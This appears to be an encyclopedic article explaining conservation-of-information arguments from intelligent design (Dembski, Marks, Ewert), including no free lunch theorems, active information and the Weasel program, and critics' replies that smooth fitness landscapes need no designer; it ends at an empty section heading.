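# Conservation-of-information arguments against evolution and against self-improving AI

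## What does it mean to say that search cannot create information?

In debates about evolution and artificial intelligence, conservation of information is the claim that a search can succeed more often than blind chance only by drawing on information that already existed. A search here is any process that tries candidates from a set of possibilities until one meets a condition. Examples include trying combinations on a lock and running a program that tests thousands of wing shapes for drag. Some theoretical biologists, including Stuart Kauffman, also describe evolution as a search through the enormous set of possible organisms.

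Advocates of intelligent design use the claim against Darwinian evolution. Natural selection finds working enzymes far more often than a random shuffling of molecules would, so they argue that it must use information from another source, which they take to be ultimately a mind. In the words of Mind Matters (2025), a news site that covers their work, "the guidance itself must come from somewhere." More recently, they have applied the claim to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the system or methods that will make the next improvement. In the podcast episode *Why Intelligence is Necessary to Explain Nature's Functional Information* (ID the Future, 2026), the mathematician William Dembski said that conservation of information shows AI systems cannot reach superintelligence by learning from themselves. Some machine-learning researchers have reached similar-sounding conclusions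 independently of Dembski.

In the National Center for Science Education's *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?* (2007), the biologist Joe Felsenstein, a critic of intelligent design, defines it as the claim that there is evidence that a designer, not natural selection, produced major features of life. Felsenstein thinks little of the movement's positive claims about a designer, but treats its case against natural selection as a scientific argument that needs an answer.

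Dembski, Robert Marks and Winston Ewert have done most of the mathematical work. Dembski holds doctorates in mathematics and philosophy and a divinity degree, and is a senior fellow of the Discovery Institute, the movement's main organisation. Marks is an electrical and computer engineer at Baylor University in Texas, and wrote *The Search for a Search* (2010) with Dembski. Ewert joined them for a 2013 paper containing the theorem Dembski considers their most important. According to Dembski's *Conservation of Information* (2022), the idea served mostly as "a forensic tool" for catching programmers who had slipped the answer into their simulations of evolution until about 2007, and the theorems came later.

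### A marked cell on a grid

Suppose a square grid has 1,024 cells along each side, 1,048,576 in all. One cell is marked, and a player may look at 8,192 cells to find it. The grid is the search space and the marked cell is the target. A player who picks cells at random, without repeats, finds the target with probability 8,192/1,048,576, or 1 in 128. The chance that blind random sampling hits the target is called the baseline, written *p*.

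Now every cell contains a number, which is higher the closer the cell is to the mark, counting steps up, down, left and right. The player starts anywhere, looks at the four neighbouring cells, moves to one with a higher number and repeats. Even if the player starts in the corner opposite the mark, the walk takes 2,046 moves and at most 8,185 looks, so the player is certain to arrive. The probability of success has risen from *p* = 1/128 to *q* = 1. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, measure this gain as log2(*q*/*p*) and call it active information. Here it is 7 bits.

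The numbers on the grid form a fitness landscape. In the biological version, each cell is a genome, neighbouring cells differ by one mutation, and the number is the fitness of an organism with that genome. Walking uphill works only because this landscape is smooth, meaning that similar candidates have similar values. If the numbers are shuffled among the cells, the player soon gets stuck on a middling cell that happens to have a higher number than its four neighbours. Felsenstein, writing for the National Center for Science Education, compares a mutation on a realistic landscape to a step on a mountainside, which takes the walker a little up or down. With the numbers shuffled, one step would take the walker to the altitude of a random spot on the globe.

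The dispute is about where the numbers came from. Dembski's favourite illustration, in Evolution News & Views' *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (2012), is an Easter egg hunt in a vast field. A child wandering blindly will almost certainly fail, while one who is told "warmer" and "colder" by someone who knows where the egg is will probably succeed. Dembski argues that the right directions were one set among a great many possible sets, and that finding them was as hard as finding the egg. On the grid, this holds for the simplest kind of guidance, a map with a single X. There are 1,048,576 such maps and one of them is right, so a player who draws a map at random does no better than one who picks a cell at random.

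That reasoning treats the guidance as something that had to be picked at random. This is a fair description of a map drawn by someone who didn't know where the target was. It is much harder to say whether it describes the relation between genomes and fitness, which follows from physics and chemistry, and much of the dispute over evolution is about this question.

The word "target" is also a problem because it suggests that someone is aiming. In Evolution News & Views, Dembski concedes that this worry has merit, but answers that the mathematics needs only a set of possibilities and a subset of it. Dembski's example is the set of all chains of 100 amino acids, with the chains that fold, and so might work as proteins, as the target. Citing mutation experiments that began with the work of Robert Sauer, Dembski estimates that at most 1 in 10^60 chains fold, which is about 199 bits of difficulty.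 This figure assumes that every chain is equally likely, and it applies to a single blind draw. It does not give the odds for a process that begins from a chain that already folds.

### Four things called information

Participants in this debate use "information" to mean at least four different quantities. All are measured in bits, but an argument that is sound for one may fail for another.

The simplest measure of information is improbability. An event with probability *p* carries −log2 *p* bits, so three heads in a row from a fair coin, a 1-in-8 event, carry 3 bits, and a royal flush in poker carries about 19. Dembski adopts this measure in *Intelligent Design as a Theory of Information* (1997). A footnote in his *The Conservation of Information* (2006) adds that information theorists call it surprisal and that the argument requires nothing more. Surprisal applies to a single event and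 has a value only once someone has specified the probabilities.

Shannon entropy is the average of that quantity over everything a source might produce: H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log2 *p*ᵢ. It measures uncertainty before the outcome is known, so it describes the source, not any one message. If the 26 letters and the space were equally common in English, each character would carry 4.76 bits. But E is far more common than Z, so the true average is lower. Dembski and Marks use a figure of about 4.05 bits.

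Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Dembski's 1997 paper gives an example without using the term. Alice and Bob toss a fair coin five times, but Alice misses the last toss and Bob misses the first. Each sees 4 bits and together they see 5, so they share 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 bits, one for each of the middle three tosses. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing data cannot increase the mutual information between the data and something else. For example, Bob cannot learn the first toss by processing his record of the other four.

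The fourth quantity, algorithmic information (also called Kolmogorov complexity), is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Its definition uses no probabilities, though its value depends somewhat on the programming language. A string of a million zeros has very little algorithmic information because "print a million zeros" is a short instruction, while random noise has a great deal.

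One sequence of coin tosses is enough to show how the four differ. Suppose a bent coin lands heads a quarter of the time, and someone tosses it 1,000 times and gets heads every time.

| Quantity | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability | 2,000 bits | Each head has probability 1/4, worth 2 bits |
| Shannon entropy | about 811 bits | The average over all possible runs of 1,000 tosses, whatever came up this time |
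| Mutual information with the position of the marked cell | 0 bits | The coin has no connection with the grid |
| Algorithmic information | at most about 120 bits | The 15 characters `print("H"*1000)` are a complete program for it in Python |

Only the zero matters to the player on the grid, because a sequence unrelated to the target doesn't help find it, however improbable the sequence is.

A more ordinary run from the same coin, with 250 or so scattered heads, has an improbability close to 811 bits, and its shortest program will almost always be about that long too. The Talk.Origins Archive's *Information Theory and Creationism* (2005), a critique of Dembski, therefore goes too far when it denies any relationship between a string's probability and its algorithmic information. Improbability in bits and algorithmic information are nearly equal for the typical output of a random source. They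 diverge for strings with a striking pattern, which are the strings at issue in the debate about design. The critique has a better point about vocabulary. Dembski uses "complex" to mean improbable, but he also describes the complex information that interests design theorists as taking the form of "highly compressible" strings, which are simple by the algorithmic measure. The two statements are consistent, but a reader who takes "complex information" in its algorithmic sense will get the argument backwards.

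### Before intelligent design

The intuition is older than the intelligent design movement. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. Léon Brillouin, a French physicist who worked on quantum theory and later on information theory, wrote in a 1962 book that an electronic computer creates no new information but, as Dembski and Marks quote it, "performs a very valuable transformation of known information". He meant that the answer to a calculation depends entirely on what went in. On ID the Future, Dembski counts Brillouin's remark as an early, informal version of the law.

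Dembski took the phrase "law of conservation of information" from Peter Medawar, a British biologist who won the Nobel Prize in 1960. Dembski credits Medawar's 1984 book *The Limits of Science*, but Medawar had been using the expression for twenty years by then. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, Medawar (1964) used it against John Stuart Mill's view that scientists reach general laws by induction from observed facts. Medawar replied that deduction only brings out what the premises already contain, as a theorem of Euclid is already there in the axioms, and that no one can get with certainty from a set of observations to a generalisation containing more information than the observations did. In Medawar's view, scientists arrive at general hypotheses "by guesswork", which he also called inspiration, and then test them by experiment. He used the law to criticise Mill's account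 of scientific reasoning and did not conclude that knowledge cannot grow.

The 1984 version, whose wording is reproduced in LearnTheBible's *Law of Conservation of Information*, is more formal. It states that no process of logical reasoning, including any "computer-programmable operation", can enlarge the information content of the axioms, premises or observation statements from which it starts. Medawar used the law to explain why science cannot answer questions about "first and last things", such as how everything began, what we are all here for and what the point of living is. William Havender, reviewing the book in Reason's *Minor Insight from a Major Figure*, objected that the law rules out such answers only if the observations contain no clues to them, which Medawar never argued. The same objection applies to any rule that output cannot exceed input, because the rule does not limit anything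 until someone has established how much information the input contains.

Meanwhile, the computer scientist Tom English applied the phrase to optimisation programs in 1996, in connection with the no free lunch theorem, the result that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. As Dembski explains in ID the Future's *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026), physicists use the phrase differently, to mean that a complete description of the present would in principle let one reconstruct the past, including the contents of a burnt library.

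Dembski's law differs from Medawar's first in the quantity it covers. Medawar wrote about the content of statements. Dembski wrote in 1997 about "complex specified information", meaning an outcome that is improbable and also fits a pattern someone could have given independently of it. An archer produces some by painting a bull's-eye and then hitting it, but not by painting one around an arrow already in the wall. A scrambled photograph shows that the two quantities differ. If the pixels in a picture of a flower are rearranged by a known rule, the picture no longer looks like a flower, but it has lost no information, as Felsenstein observes for the National Center for Science Education, because anyone with the rule can restore it.

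Dembski's 1997 argument proceeds by elimination, starting from the premise that natural causes consist of necessity and chance. Necessity adds no information, because an outcome that had to happen has probability 1 and so carries zero bits, just as a second copy of *Hamlet* adds nothing to the first. Medawar's position is close to this. Chance can produce improbable outcomes, and it can produce simple patterns, but Dembski holds that it cannot produce outcomes that are both highly improbable and patterned. He says that necessity and chance cannot do so together either, as mutation and selection, because if their contributions are laid out in sequence, the specified information does not appear at any step. The argument depends almost entirely on this last claim, and the Talk.Origins Archive complained, with some justice, that Dembski asserts it without showing why it should be true. His later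 work with Marks and Ewert puts less emphasis on specified patterns and more on the information a successful search requires, where there are definite probabilities to calculate with.

The other large difference is the role of chance. Dembski says on ID the Future that Medawar was probably thinking of deterministic computation, whereas Dembski's law is supposed to hold for random processes too. But Medawar thought new ideas entered science as guesses, with experiments sorting the good ones from the bad. That kind of trial and error looks much like mutation and selection, and Dembski's law is meant to cover it.

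## What do the conservation theorems prove?

Trial and error beats blind chance on some problems and does worse on others. In 1997 the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, across all possible problems, the gains and losses cancel exactly. This result is called the no free lunch theorem, and Dembski based his 2002 book *No Free Lunch* on it. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), one of many replies to the book, by the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, proves the theorem in only a few lines.

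### Why no order of looking helps

The theorem concerns a finite set of points, each with a value from a fixed list. A search method checks the value of one point at a time. It can choose each point by any rule, including one that uses all the values found so far and coin tosses, but it can't check the same point twice. Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over every possible assignment of values to points, with each assignment counted equally, every method has the same chance of finding a value above a given threshold within a given number of checks.

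Häggström's proof starts by picking one of the assignments at random. Because all are equally likely, this is the same as rolling a separate fair die for each point. (With two ordinary dice, all 36 outcomes are equally likely exactly when both dice are fair and neither affects the other.) Whatever values a method has already seen, the value at the next point it picks is therefore equally likely to be any on the list. Every method yields a series of independent rolls of a fair die, so no method has better odds than another.

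A reader can check this by hand with three points, A, B and C, each with the value 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign the values, and the player may look at two points to find a 1.

| A | B | C | Look at A, then B | Look at C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | misses | misses |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | misses | finds |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | finds | finds |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | finds | finds |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | finds | misses |
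| 1 | 0 | 1 | finds | finds |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | finds | finds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | finds | finds |

Each method succeeds on six of the eight assignments, though not the same six. Every other method also succeeds on six, because a player fails only when both points they look at have a 0, and any two points both have a 0 in two assignments.

The tie depends on counting all eight possibilities. If the player knows that the values never fall from A to B to C, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. Looking at C and then B succeeds in three of these four, while looking at A and then B succeeds in only two. Häggström takes Wolpert and Macready's lesson to be that an efficient search has to use some prior knowledge of this kind.

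Häggström points out that the proof works whenever shuffling the values among the points would leave the probabilities unchanged, even if some assignments are more likely than others. A well-shuffled deck of cards spread face down on a table meets this condition, and no system for turning over the cards finds the ace of spades faster than any other. In Häggström's view, this obvious fact is more or less the whole content of the theorem, and he is scathing about two researchers, Ho and Pepyne, who compared the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

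Dembski now distinguishes the no free lunch theorem from conservation of information, though he called the two related on ID the Future. The theorem compares search methods by their average performance and doesn't assign a number to any single successful search. His work with Marks was meant to provide that number.

### Active information

In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks divide the difficulty of a search into two parts. The baseline information, −log2 *p*, measures how hard the target is to hit by blind sampling. If a better search succeeds with probability *q*, then −log2 *q* is the difficulty that remains. The active information is the difference between them, log2(*q*/*p*). (Their own terms for the other two quantities are "endogenous" and "exogenous" information.)

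Their example is a combination lock with five wheels numbered 0 to 9. A burglar with time for eight tries has a chance of 8 in 100,000, which is 13.6 bits of baseline information. If the burglar learns that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations are left, so the chance rises to 8 in 3,125 and the remaining difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The tip provides 5 bits of active information because it makes success 32 times as likely. A false tip can make active information negative, as when it leads the burglar to try only odd digits, which can't open this lock.

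Dembski and Marks use "active information" both for this number and for the specific information that someone has built into the search, and they call the two uses equivalent. But the number can be positive even when nobody has built in any such information. A burglar with no tip might never try odd digits because he thinks they are unlucky. On a lock whose digits all happen to be even, he also has 5 bits of active information. Only one lock in 32 has all even digits, and he is certain to fail on the rest, so averaged over all locks, the superstition doesn't improve his chance of success. Positive active information shows that a search suits its problem, but not how it came to do so.

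The figure also depends on the choice of baseline. On the grid of 1,048,576 cells, the uphill walk gained 7 bits over 8,192 random looks. Measured against a single random look, it would gain 20 bits, 13 of them from having 8,192 looks. Dembski and Marks likewise point out that if the target is rare, 1,024 random tries gain about 10 bits over a single try, only 1 bit more than 512 tries do.

More importantly, someone has to decide which probabilities represent a blind search. Dembski and Marks make all possibilities equally likely, citing Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, an 18th-century rule for people with no prior knowledge. They acknowledge that other baselines are possible, but with theirs, any departure from equal probabilities that favours the target counts as active information. Knowing how common each amino acid is, for example, supplies about a quarter of the bits needed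 to find the sequence of one version of cytochrome c, a protein that they treat as a chain of 113 amino acids. If ordinary chemistry makes some amino acids more common than others, that counts as information even if nobody put it there.

### The Weasel program

The best-known application of these measures is to a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. The program starts with a random string of letters and spaces, makes copies of it with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from *Hamlet*, and repeats. Dawkins wanted to show how much faster cumulative selection is than random typing.

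The line has 28 characters, each of which could be any of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and a space). Random typing therefore produces it with probability 1/27^28, or about 1 in 10^40, and the baseline information is 28 × log2 27, or about 133 bits. Dembski and Marks calculate that a blind search would generate an average of 1.59 × 10^42 bits of text before finding the line.

Dembski and Marks model Dawkins's Weasel program as a "partitioned search". In each round, the program guesses the whole phrase, locks the correct characters in place, and redraws the others for the next round. The chance that a given character is right within *Q* rounds is 1 − (26/27)^*Q*, so the chance that all 28 are right is [1 − (26/27)^*Q*]^28. After 100 rounds, this is 0.52. The fair comparison is with the chance that at least one of 100 randomly typed phrases is right.

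| | Probability of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random phrases | about 8 × 10^−39 | 126.5 bits at the start |
| 100 rounds of partitioned search | 0.52 | 0.9 bits remaining |
| Difference | | 125.6 bits of active information |

The program as Dawkins describes it doesn't lock correct letters in place, so they can mutate back into wrong ones. In a section of a 2025 monograph, reposted as *There is still no free lunch re* (2025), Dembski instead describes the program as climbing a landscape with exactly one peak. The versions with and without locking run at different speeds, but both get their active information by comparing each string with a stored copy of the answer. Dembski and Marks mention a method that shows how much these comparisons can reveal. The searcher guesses a row of As, then a row of Bs, and so on through the alphabet. If each reply shows which positions match,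 26 guesses are enough to identify a phrase of any length.

Dawkins conceded in the book that the program is misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. So for the Weasel program, Dembski and Marks are right that the program contained the answer from the start. Each of the 27^28 phrases of that length has its own single-peaked landscape, so picking out the landscape that leads to this phrase takes 133 bits, the same number as picking out the phrase itself.

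### Searching for a search

Dembski's general theorem extends this equality to any search. Some searches in a collection may be excellent and others useless, but if one is picked at random, its average probability of success is no greater than *p*. Let *F* be the fraction of searches that succeed with probability *q* or more. Those searches contribute at least *F* × *q* to the average, and the rest contribute at least zero. So *F* × *q* is at most *p*, and *F* is at most *p*/*q*.

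This is Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. For example, if the average income in a town is £20,000 and no one has a negative income, at most a tenth of the people can have incomes of £200,000 or more.

If *p* is 1/10,000 and *q* is 1/2, at most 1 search in 5,000 can be that good. The active information of such a search is log2 5,000, or 12.3 bits, and the improbability of drawing one at random is at least 12.3 bits. The two are equal if, for example, the collection has 10,000 searches, of which two succeed half the time and the others never do. Drawing a search at random from this collection and running it succeeds with probability 1/5,000 × 1/2 = 1/10,000, which is the same as *p*.

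In 2006, Dembski used the law of large numbers and some measure theory to prove the bound for a search that is certain to succeed. He extended it to other values of *q* in a remark. The 2010 paper by Dembski and Marks contains a "vertical" no free lunch theorem, according to which the difficulty of finding a good search grows exponentially with the active information required. Under the *p*/*q* bound, each extra bit of active information halves the fraction of searches that could supply it.

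A related theorem fixes the search method and varies the problem. In *The Famine of Forte* (2016), George Montañez pairs every possible set of *k* targets in a search space with every possible body of clues up to some length. The clues might be a fitness function, a set of training data or a spy's reports. For any one method, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of these pairs give a chance per look of *q* or more of finding a target, where *p* is *k* divided by the size of the space. Montañez was then in Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and had already published with Dembski, Marks and Ewert.

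*Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (2020) contains a version that also fixes the clues, so only the targets vary. It covers any measure of success that adds up the probability a method gives to each target. In the Easter egg hunt, the caller gives the child the same directions every time while someone else moves the egg to each possible hiding place in turn, so the directions help with only a few of those places.

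### The assumption about averages

Markov's inequality is beyond dispute, but it doesn't establish that the searches in a collection succeed, on average, no more often than blind sampling. In the 2006 paper, Dembski assumes this as a condition on the random search for a search. If the average were instead 1/10, as many as a fifth of the searches could succeed half the time, and finding a good one would be easy.

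There are several ways to make the assumption true, and all of them treat the possible targets equally. The 2013 theorem of Dembski, Ewert and Marks describes a search by six components, which determine such things as where it starts, what it learns at each point, where it goes next and which candidate it finally puts forward. *Dembski's, Ewert's and Marks's Concept of a Search Applied to Exhaustive Searches* (2013) quotes Ewert's explanation that picking a search at random implies picking each component at random. That includes the component that chooses the final answer, so a search could look at every cell of the grid, including the marked one, and then put forward a different cell. Because the collection includes such searches, it isn't surprising that the average is no better than chance.

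Montañez gets the same evenness by pairing every target with every body of clues, so misleading clues are as common as helpful ones. Montañez notes that targets and clues are tightly coupled in many natural settings. For instance, an engineer looking for low-drag wings measures drag, and those measurements determine which wings count as targets.

Montañez also argues that the result answers critics who object to treating all problems as equally likely, because favourable problems are a small proportion of the set whatever their probabilities. The proportion is small, but a small share of the possibilities can have a large share of the probability. Nearly all possible strings of 28 characters are gibberish, for example, but most strings of that length in a library's books are not. Elsewhere in the paper, Montañez correctly concludes that a method can do better than chance on average only if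 the true distribution of problems is biased towards those that suit it. "Biased" is a statistical term here and doesn't imply that anyone chose the distribution.

Another theorem in the same paper doesn't use this sort of averaging. It limits the expected chance of success per look to (*I* + *D* + 1)/*B*, where *I* is the mutual information between the target and the clues, *D* measures how far the target is from being equally likely to be anywhere, and *B* is the baseline information, all in bits. On the grid, *B* is 20, and *D* is 0 if every cell is equally likely to have the mark. Suppose a friend names the right cell a quarter of the time and otherwise says nothing. Then *I* is 5 bits, so the bound is 6/20, or 30%. The player's actual chance with one look is just over 25%.

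This is probably the most defensible form of conservation of information. A search that does much better than chance needs either clues statistically connected with the target or a target whose location is predictable in advance. The theorem assigns no probability to having such clues, so it provides no reason to think having them is a remarkable coincidence.

### Dembski's case for an intelligent source

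Dembski states the argument most fully in "The Law of Conservation of Information: Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information", a monograph published in *BIO-Complexity* in 2025. His online summary, *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, compares the law to the second law of thermodynamics because both rule things out without explaining how anything gets built. The second law deals with heat and explains little about how parts are arranged. For example, a CD of a Beethoven symphony and a CD of radio noise are equivalent in terms of heat. Other scientists, such as Leroy Cronin and Robert Hazen, have proposed laws by which complex arrangements build up over time. Dembski thinks they have found the right problem, but that the missing law measures the obstacles to this buildup.

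The argument starts from a treasure map, an example Dembski had already used in 2006. Most possible maps are wrong, as are most possible directions to the Easter egg, so we have to explain how the treasure hunter got a correct one. If it came from a map-maker, we have to explain how the map-maker knew where to put the X. Each answer makes the step it explains probable but introduces another improbable step. On ID the Future, Dembski compares this to a man who plans to become a millionaire by getting a million dollars from a friend, who will get it from another friend, even though somebody eventually has to make the money.

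Dembski calls the habit of stopping too early "displacement". His favourite example is from a 2001 television debate with Eugenie Scott, then head of the National Center for Science Education. The presenter brought up the monkeys who type Shakespeare by chance, and Scott replied that natural selection is like a technician standing behind the monkey and whiting out its mistakes. Dembski objects that the technician would have to know Shakespeare. He likewise says that Dawkins explains how life could climb "Mount Improbable" by a gradual path, but not why the mountain has a gradual path instead of cliffs on every side.

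The argument does not require evolution to be false. *No Evo Challenge from Dembski* quotes an essay in which Dembski and Marks say they are not challenging common descent, gradual change or even the view that natural selection was the main mechanism. They deny that evolution creates information from scratch. The monograph compares this to car manufacture, where both a Tesla and the factory that makes it need a designer. Even if evolution makes complex organisms likely, Dembski wants to know why such a process exists.

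It is reasonable to ask where the landscapes that suit selection came from, and people outside the intelligent design movement have asked too. Dembski quotes Stuart Kauffman, who wrote in 2000 that mutation, recombination and selection work well only on certain kinds of landscape. Kauffman asked where those landscapes came from and answered, "No one knows." Dembski also points out that selection doesn't always build complexity. In ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026), he mentions a 1960s experiment in which RNA molecules, supplied with an enzyme that copied them, evolved to become simpler. So in his view, selection that produces eyes and wings must be taking an unusual and improbable form.

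Dembski says the regress has to stop somewhere because the universe has a finite history, and he gives broadly three options. One is "frontloading", where all the information was present from the beginning. Another is brute chance, perhaps with a vast number of universes to make a lucky one likely. The third, which Dembski favours, is an "irreducible intelligence", a mind that creates information and does not itself need explaining as an improbable arrangement of parts. God is his main example, though he thinks human beings and angels could also qualify.

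### From a theorem to a designer

Critics do not generally dispute the mathematics. When Joe Felsenstein and Tom English critiqued the 2013 theorem, Ewert replied that they had not disagreed with any of the paper's theorems. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (Panda's Thumb, 2015), Felsenstein explains that he and English disputed a further claim, that an evolutionary search would do no better than a blind one.

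The step from the theorem to that kind of claim is clearest in an example Dembski gives on ID the Future. An archer shoots at a target so far away that a hit is very unlikely, but a favourable wind carries the arrow there. Dembski says the wind made the hit probable but was itself improbable. Suppose the archer shoots once a day, hits the target on 1 day in 10,000 overall, and hits it half the time when the wind is favourable. Then the wind can be favourable on at most 1 day in 5,000, because otherwise the archer would hit the target more often. This is the *p*/*q* bound again, and it follows from the rules of probability without assuming that all winds are equally likely.

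However, this works only if 1 in 10,000 is the archer's hit rate over all days, including windy ones. If it is only the chance of a hit in still air, we can't infer from it how often the wind helps. The wind might blow towards the target nine days out of ten, and the archer would then hit it about 45% of the time. In the argument about evolution, *p* is the chance that blind sampling hits the target, which corresponds to shooting in still air. To conclude that helpful landscapes are improbable, Dembski must assume that *p* is also the average chance of success over all the landscapes nature might have had. Panda's Thumb's *Conservation of arguments* (2025) rejects this assumption, arguing that smooth landscapes would be improbable only if all landscapes were equally likely.

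The regress has the same problem, because each new level needs its own assumption about averages. Dembski's 2006 claim that the difficulty "only gets worse" at higher levels is also too strong. By his own theorem, the difficulty at the next level is at least as great, but it can be equal, as it is with the maps.

Dembski distinguishes displacement from the mathematics, calling it an "inductively confirmed" finding about particular programs, but then argues that the theorems make it unnecessary to check each program. He compares them to the rule that if 101 letters go into 100 mailboxes, some box must hold more than one. But the theorems show only that a successful search is untypical of a certain collection of searches, which doesn't establish that a programmer put the answer in.

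Critics of the monograph, in the discussion under Roy's *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, give a case where this matters. Some evolutionary programs search for the shortest network of lines that joins a given set of points. Marks, Ewert and Dembski found that a programmer had tuned one of these programs to work better. The critics reply that the tuning was the same for every set of points, while the answer is different for each set, so the tuning cannot have contained the answer. Such a program does have active information, but it is general, more like the information that values rise from A to C than like a stored copy of the Weasel phrase.

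The theorems give even less support for a choice among the three ultimate sources, as the example of frontloading shows. In 1997 Dembski held that an outcome that had to happen carries zero bits. By that rule, if the laws of physics make fitness landscapes smooth, the smoothness carries zero bits, unless someone can say how probable it was that the universe would have those laws. One participant in the discussion of the monograph suggests that its argument is more about fine-tuning, or why the universe is so well suited to life, than against evolution. That seems right, and such an argument needs probabilities for laws of nature, which the theorems do not provide.

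Dembski exempts the irreducible intelligence from the accounting by definition. But the theorems apply to anything that raises the chance of success, whether a wind, a landscape or a mind that reliably picks the right map. Someone who holds that the laws of physics need no further explanation is claiming the same exemption for those laws. Dembski finds that option absurd and thinks a mind is a more satisfying final explanation, but this is a philosophical judgement. In 2006 he wrote more cautiously that his theorem offers "conceptual space within which to marshal and assess" evidence for an intelligent source.

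## Do the theorems rule out evolution by natural selection?

Häggström proved the no free lunch theorem to show that it has no bearing on evolution. His proof depends on setting the value of each point by a separate roll of a die. In biological terms, the fitness of each possible genome would have to be independent of the fitness of every other. Anyone who uses the theorem against natural selection therefore has to show that nature works roughly like this. On Häggström's reading of *No Free Lunch*, Dembski offers an argument against Darwin whether or not nature works this way.

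### The dilemma

Dembski's argument compares the real fitness landscape with one drawn at random from all possible landscapes, each equally likely (a uniform measure). If the real landscape looks like a random one, natural selection does no better than blind search and cannot have produced complex organisms. If it doesn't, Dembski concludes that an intelligent designer must have set it up. Häggström observes that the argument rejects Darwinism in both cases.

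Häggström agrees that blind search is hopeless. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and he guesses that the chance of a random one producing a complex animal or plant is at best 1 in 10^1,000. He also agrees that natural selection would fail on a fitness landscape chosen uniformly at random. But he argues that real fitness landscapes are nothing like random ones, and that this difference is not evidence of a designer.

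### One mutation or 2.25 billion

Under the uniform measure, knowing a genome's fitness doesn't help predict the fitness of its neighbours. Biologists call such a landscape "white noise". A single mutation on it has the same effect on fitness as replacing the whole genome with a random one.

Felsenstein quantified this in a February 2025 post on Panda's Thumb. DNA has four bases, so a random sequence differs from a given genome at about three quarters of its sites. For the human genome, which has about 3 billion sites, that is about 2.25 billion differences. On a white-noise landscape, changing one site would therefore be as damaging, on average, as changing 2.25 billion. Häggström remarks that if this were true, we would all be dead, given the human mutation rate.

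Real mutations are usually much milder. Replacing one amino acid often leaves a protein working, while replacing all of them at random destroys it. Felsenstein told the National Center for Science Education that he probably has a mutation in a smell-receptor gene that makes lettuce taste bitter to him but has not killed him.

The uniform measure also gives unrealistic results for combinations of mutations. Suppose two mutations at distant sites are each slightly harmful. A biologist would expect an organism with both to be less fit than an organism with either one. On a white-noise landscape, the double mutant's fitness is drawn at random, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the original, the two single mutants and itself. Felsenstein points out in *Dembski's argument in Chicago* (The Panda's Thumb, 2014) that the double mutant would be the worst of the four only a quarter of the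 time, and would be fitter than the original a quarter of the time. For this to happen throughout the genome, every site would have to interact strongly with every other.

If real landscapes were like this, bacteria could not evolve resistance to antibiotics, and farmers could not improve their animals through selective breeding. Yet Dembski accepts in *No Free Lunch* that experiments have shown pathogens evolving resistance "via the Darwinian mechanism". Felsenstein thinks this undercuts the whole argument. Dembski could reply that resistance is a small change and a wing is a large one, but that distinction would have to come from biology, because the no free lunch theorem applies to easy targets as well as hard ones.

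### Ignorance and evidence

Dembski and Marks justify assuming equal probabilities with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason. Mind Matters defends the principle by arguing that if you have no idea whether a die is loaded, you should still give each face a one-in-six chance.

This is sensible advice for the first roll of an unfamiliar die, but less helpful for fitness landscapes, because the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. Suppose fitness has ten levels, and we know nothing about two neighbouring genomes. If we treat every pair of levels as equally likely, the probability that the genomes have the same fitness is one in ten. If we treat "same fitness" and "different fitness" as equally likely, it is one in two. The principle gives no basis for choosing between these lists.

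Biologists know something about mutations, and the uniform measure cannot take that knowledge into account. Häggström shows this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone measures the fitness of 2,000 genomes, chosen as 1,000 pairs of neighbours, with each pair far from all the others. Within every pair the two values are very close, while values from different pairs mostly differ much more. Any scientist would take this as strong evidence that neighbours tend to have similar fitness, and would expect the same of the next pair. But under the uniform measure, these results don't change the probability that the next pair's values will differ widely, because each genome's fitness is independent of all the others.

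Häggström uses the experiment to answer the defence that a uniform measure is fair because it includes every landscape, even smooth ones. It does include them, but it gives them so little probability that even overwhelming evidence for smoothness makes no practical difference. Someone who was merely sceptical about smoothness would change their mind quickly. Suppose they initially give smooth landscapes one chance in a million, and that neighbours match nine times in ten on a smooth landscape but one time in ten on a random one. Each matching pair multiplies the odds of smoothness by nine, so after eight matching pairs the odds are about 43 to 1 in favour.

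The evidence from mutations is enough to reject the uniform measure, but it doesn't show which measure is right. Häggström's case against Dembski requires only the rejection. He thinks it would be interesting to find a measure that takes better account of all the possibilities, but he warns that the obstacles are large and may be insurmountable.

### Smoothness without a designer

Dembski also infers that a landscape unlike white noise must be the work of a designer. Häggström calls this "incredibly silly" because uniform distributions have no special status as descriptions of what the laws of nature produce. They are rarely good models of physical or biological systems, so scientists routinely find that they fail. He attributes the similar fitness of neighbouring genomes to the general tendency of similar causes to have similar effects. For example, most single-base mutations in humans have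 no detectable effect on fitness. Biologists explain this by the fact that most human DNA doesn't code for anything, which they can in turn explain by biochemistry.

Richard Wein, an earlier critic, had also appealed to the principle that similar causes tend to have similar effects, and Dembski dismissed this as "bogus". The principle is only a rule of thumb, since a very small change can sometimes have a very large effect, but the uniform measure requires it to fail everywhere.

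### Coevolution and changing landscapes

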